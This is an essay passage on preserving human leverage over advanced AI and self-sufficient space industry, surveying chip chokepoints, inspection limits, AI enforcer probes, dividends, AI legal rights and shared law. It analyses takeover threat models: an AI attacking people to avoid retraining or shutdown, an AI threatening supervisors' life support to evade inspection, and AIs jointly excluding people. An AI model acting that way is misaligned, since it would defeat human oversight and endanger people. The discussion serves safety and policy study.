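Joint control of supplies would give more than one country leverage over those who depend on the supplies. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the philosopher William MacAskill points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have essential parts of the chip supply chain. New chip factories take years to build, so these countries would have considerable bargaining power early in a period of very fast AI progress. MacAskill suggests that American allies build more of the most advanced factories to strengthen that position.

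The effect of shared control would depend heavily on the voting rule. Suppose five governments supervise launches, and each independently objects to one launch in ten. If every government has a veto, only 59 percent of launches go ahead. If three votes are enough to approve a launch, 99 percent go ahead, but no single government can block one. A veto gives each country leverage but causes many delays, and a company tired of waiting would look for a launch site outside the group.

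Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, shows that a dominant country will sometimes share control. The United States initially led it under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements began after five years, and the new terms took effect four years later. MacAskill thinks other countries were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary. The United States started with a majority of the votes and gave it up in the permanent agreements. But it still had the best rockets and the largest market, so it kept the means to protect itself.

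A more drastic proposal would use the threat of halting chip production as a deterrent. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggest a "dead hand" that people could trigger in an emergency to cripple production of the most advanced AI chips. An AI would lose more than people would, because people could still do most ordinary computing on older chips. The threat could work well while the AI needed new chips every year, but it would be much weaker against an industry in the asteroid belt with a ten-year stock of spares. People could also trigger the dead hand only once.

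### Limits on growth and departure

Inspectors in the asteroid belt need to reach a plant before it grows too large for them to inspect. The longest wait for a visit to Mars is about 34 months, so a plant there would have to grow by less than 28 percent a year to avoid doubling in size between inspections. At that pace, it would be about 12 times its original size after ten years, compared with about 1,000 times for a plant that doubled every year. Inspectors already in orbit around Mars would allow a looser limit.

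MacAskill would start with rules that take effect only when some event occurs, such as the space economy reaching 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept that more readily than an immediate ban. However, this threshold needs a better definition. Space already accounts for about 0.6 percent of the world economy. If it grew by 9 percent a year and the rest by 3 percent, it would pass 1 percent in about nine years, perhaps before any mines were operating in space. A limit based on the mass of machinery manufactured beyond Earth would better reflect the real concern.

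MacAskill also proposes international caps on how many chips or power plants countries build each year. The United States could announce a cap on new power plants and keep to it, and China could match it, because neither government wants growth fast enough to upset the political order. Each could see whether the other was complying and respond the next year, which should work reasonably well for power plants on Earth. A country that secretly built a plant in the asteroid belt might gain a larger lead before anyone noticed, though the plant's heat could reveal it.

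The case for limits on leaving the solar system is that nearly all the resources anyone will ever use are around other stars, and nobody could catch a probe that left at close to the speed of light. MacAskill suggests that new space laws include a clause requiring international agreement for interstellar travel or claims to resources outside the solar system. Science missions could be exempt. Nobody is about to leave, so countries would give up almost nothing by accepting the clause today, and MacAskill thinks it might therefore meet little resistance.

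An agreement that covers a colony many light-years away needs local enforcement. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore proposes that every departing probe carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a few rules. This "nightwatchman" would stay stronger than anyone else in the colony and would let no new probe leave without a copy of itself. It would prevent theft of other colonies' resources, attempts to destroy large parts of the universe, and vast suffering. The inhabitants would otherwise govern themselves. Legitimate authorities could send the nightwatchman new rules.

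The same design could serve as a permanent inspector in the asteroid belt. Once industry becomes independent, it is the only proposal here that might work better than any threat from Earth, but it gives the decisive leverage to a machine. Forethought acknowledges that bad rules could become permanent and that one software error could affect every copy. Using different designs would spread the risk but add chances of failure. If each design had a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, ten designs would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one. Forethought would probably oppose the idea unless engineers could guarantee that the machine would enforce only its narrow set of rules.

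### Dividends, settlers and supervisors

Most people will never control a rocket or a chip factory, but they could own part of an industry that does. A commenter on *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, a shorter piece by MacAskill, describes a Foresight Institute proposal for national and regional funds. The funds would own shares in AI infrastructure, robots and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens.

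Such a stake would be easiest to negotiate before the industry was worth much, because the owners would give up little at first. Suppose a fund for everyone on Earth owned a tenth of all industry in space. Each person would get about $12 a year if that industry earned $1 trillion annually, and about $1,200 if it earned $100 trillion. People would benefit from the growth even if nobody needed their work.

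But a dividend gives people income more than leverage. Shareholders could vote to replace a company's managers, but that would achieve little if the AI systems running its mines ignored the new managers. Even governments that depend on voters can cut these payments. In 2016, after oil revenue fell, Alaska's governor roughly halved the dividend that the state pays residents from its oil fund, and the state's highest court allowed it.

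Another option, which MacAskill mentions, is international rules that require people to supervise tasks done by robots. These rules could delay a wholly automated economy. The supervisors could refuse to approve something dangerous, and a strike would stop the work. This leverage would be unusually widespread because the workers themselves would hold it. They would have no real leverage, however, if one person had to approve thousands of decisions an hour.

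Supervisors on Earth would be cheap, but a signal takes at least 26 minutes to reach Ceres and return, so a government could require some of them to live beside the machines. This would be extremely expensive for a 500-tonne factory, because a station for a crew of eight would weigh about as much as the factory. The burden would be small for a large industry. A billion-tonne industry with one resident for every 1,000 tonnes would have a million residents. At 20 kilowatts each, they would need 20 gigawatts, about 0.1% of the power humanity uses today.

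The more serious objection is that the residents could become hostages. They would depend on machines for air, so an AI that wanted to avoid inspection could threaten them far more easily than they could threaten it. The residents would add to human leverage only if they controlled their own life support, which would make their towns more expensive.

### Contracts and property for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein argue that people would be safer if AI systems had some legal rights. Today an AI is the property of the company that made it. A company that finds its AI pursuing goals the company doesn't share will probably retrain it or switch it off. As in Saklakov's model, that prospect gives the AI a reason to attack. Salib and Goldstein model the result as a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

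They reject simpler solutions. Threatening to punish the AI adds little, because it already expects people to shut it down. A promise never to shut it down would be hard to believe, because keeping the promise would have drawbacks for people, and they might break it before the AI became too strong to shut down. A peace contract wouldn't work either, because if one side destroyed or permanently disempowered the other in a war, the loser could not sue.

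Courts can enforce smaller deals. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do. An AI might sell a cure for a cancer in return for computing time. Each sale would leave both sides better off, and the prospect of many more would give both a reason to keep the peace.

In one version of their model, a side that destroys the other ends with a payoff of 10. If both attack, each gets 2. Each round of honest trade adds 4 to both sides' payoffs, so three rounds add 12, more than a side would get by attacking. If each round added only 3, the total would be 9 and attacking would yield more. Even with the original numbers, a side that expects an attack should attack too, so the rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

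Salib and Goldstein also consider the cost of war. If a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40 percent. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gave each side more than that. But if the AI had a 90 percent chance of winning, it could expect 72 percent from war and people only 8 percent. A peaceful split could still benefit both, but people might get only slightly more than 8 percent. Avoiding war is therefore much easier than keeping a large human share.

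Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to these rights so that AIs could not use their wealth to become unbeatable. AIs could not improve their own capabilities without human oversight, and rules could stop them from buying weapons or political influence. They would have to give regulators records of how they used their computing power. Salib and Goldstein would also deny them any right to copy themselves freely. That last restriction conflicts with self-copying industry. An AI with enough money could buy a launch for a self-copying factory, so regulators would have to watch its launch purchases as closely as its weapons purchases.

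Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that had nothing to gain from trading with people and nothing to lose in a war with them. They think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to reach that point, since even a very capable one could save time by leaving some tasks to people. Industry beyond Earth could make that point easier to reach, because an AI could ignore people without being nearly omnipotent if its factories ran without them and their rockets couldn't reach it.

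Contract and property rights would preserve human leverage only while AIs depended on people. Most of that leverage would belong to people with something to sell. AI companies would bear much of the cost, because they could no longer take everything their systems earned. Salib and Goldstein favor granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, because giving up that income would show that people were serious about cooperating. Withdrawing the rights later might be hard, though Salib and Goldstein expect people to do so quickly if an AI caused a disaster.

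### Shared law and its enforcer

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares a future with very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree with no skills to sell needs the locals to respect property and keep the peace, but doesn't need them to share the retiree's values. People could likewise live on "retirement income" from what they owned in a world run by robots.

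Hanson's argument depends on the robots using the same law among themselves. They would need secure property to trade with one another, and taking it from people might make them all feel less safe. This gives them an incentive to respect human property even if they don't like people. But a group can respect property among its own members and deny it to others. In 1823 the US Supreme Court ruled that Native Americans could occupy their land but could sell it only to the government, while settlers continued to buy and sell land freely. Hanson's students provided a smaller example. Most wanted robots to be weak and low in status, and when Hanson asked what should happen if he became a robot, they said he should lose all human privileges.

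A commenter on Hanson's essay adds that shared law would have to stop any one party from gaining too much power. Many competing AIs might protect a legal order because each feared the others, but a single dominant AI would have no such reason.

*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, August 2026) defends markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future, including large settlements in space. It favors clear private property there, even if whoever arrives first gets it, over common ownership or an equal division among everyone. Common owners may have little reason to put a resource to good use, and a few holdouts could block a project that needs thousands of small owners to agree. An early lead also may not last. John D. Rockefeller once dominated American oil, but rivals found other sources, and the government broke up his company, Standard Oil, in 1911.

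The comparison with Standard Oil is weaker for a self-sufficient industry in the asteroid belt, because Standard Oil needed customers and American courts could reach its refineries and pipelines.

Their strongest argument is about democracy, because it offers an answer to the commitment problem. In the theory they draw on, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the rich promise to share their wealth when a revolution looks likely, but the poor expect them to stop once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because taking the vote away again usually requires a coup or broad consent. The poor can therefore keep the vote for generations, even if the threat of revolution lasted only a few years.

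Goldstein and Salib also dispute the comparison of AI-funded governments to oil states. An oil state usually owns its oil and sells it abroad, so it can ignore its citizens. If many citizens owned AI systems and paid tax on the earnings, the government would still depend on those citizens. Even if one private company owned all the AI, leaders who had to win elections would have good reason to tax that company heavily. But a government-owned asteroid mine would be much more like an oil field. Dividends for everyone would therefore be safer if citizens owned the shares directly.

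Democracy would need changes if AIs became citizens. If each AI had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power could create the most voters, so Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AIs that merely do what a particular person wants. They also doubt that the threat of revolution will disappear, since new technology could give ordinary people powerful weapons. Such weapons would do little to a machine industry in the asteroid belt, though they might frighten a government on Earth.

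Mohseni's point that somebody has to enforce the law applies to all such proposals. While people have leverage, they can enforce an agreement themselves or deter violations. Once that leverage is gone, a treaty giving people a tenth of the asteroid belt, for example, would depend on machines to uphold it. Either another AI would have to enforce the treaty, in which case that AI's attitude to people matters, or the AI bound by the treaty would need an internal constraint, which is a form of alignment.

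Salib and Goldstein's earlier paper contains a partial answer. Law often works because people know what to expect from one another, and a judge or police officer who ignores it will meet resistance from the rest. Many AIs with different owners might uphold rules in the same way, without one all-powerful enforcer. A modest amount of alignment could then achieve much more, because each AI would need only to prefer following the rules when it expected the others to. This would not help if all the AIs did better by jointly excluding people, so people would still need some goodwill from the AIs, though less than otherwise.

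### Acting before the industry exists

MacAskill wants governments to start working on agreements about space now, before one country or company can turn an early lead there into lasting dominance. The division of resources around other stars could also last an extremely long time. MacAskill expects the default to be "seizers keepers," in which whoever takes something first keeps it. Politicians will probably see the problem only a few years before large-scale settlement begins, which leaves little time to negotiate. Few experts work on space law, so a small effort to persuade them could have a large effect.

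Skeptics object that powerful AI would override such rules. A government with a decisive lead could ignore a treaty, and so could an AI that nobody could reach. Advanced AI might also be much better than today's diplomats at designing institutions, in which case people could wait and ask it for help. And if settlement is still many decades away, work on these agreements may address problems that never arise.

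The objection is persuasive about an AI that is already independent and does not care about people, but much less so about the years before that, when owners live on Earth, machines need imported chips and governments still license the rockets. Rules made in those years could decide whether the first factories have inspectors and off switches. Better advice from AI later would not restore lost leverage, because a country that had already occupied the best sites would have no reason to sign even an excellent treaty designed by an AI.

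The Outer Space Treaty offers some evidence both for and against the idea that early agreements hold. Diplomats finished it two years before anyone walked on the Moon, and no government has since claimed territory there. But no government has yet had much to gain from breaking it. Early rules can also fail by leaving out what later matters most. The treaty doesn't mention extracted minerals, which left each country free to write its own law on them.

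The growth sacrificed by waiting depends on how fast the economy would otherwise grow. Goldstein and Salib note that an economy growing 3 percent a year becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years, and they worry that a long pause for reflection would have to block that growth. A pause that applied only to space would sacrifice less at first. If energy use kept pace with output, the economy would approach the limit for solar panels on Earth's land only near the end of those 200 years. If output doubled every year, the pressure to break the agreement would come almost at once.

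MacAskill would make major new laws and institutions temporary because nobody yet knows the right rules. They would expire after perhaps 20 years, or after AI systems had done a certain amount of computing, unless governments renewed them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued in a letter to James Madison that every law should lapse after 19 years so that one generation could not bind the next.

Temporary rules conflict with the advice to settle terms while people are strong. If a limit on asteroid factories expired just after the factories became independent, people would have to renegotiate it with almost nothing to offer. Governments could avoid this by making protections such as this limit permanent and giving companies only temporary licenses to expand. If governments didn't renew a license, it would lapse, and a coded lock in the factory would stop new construction. The factory would then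 stay the same size even if talks failed, as long as nobody had replaced the lock.
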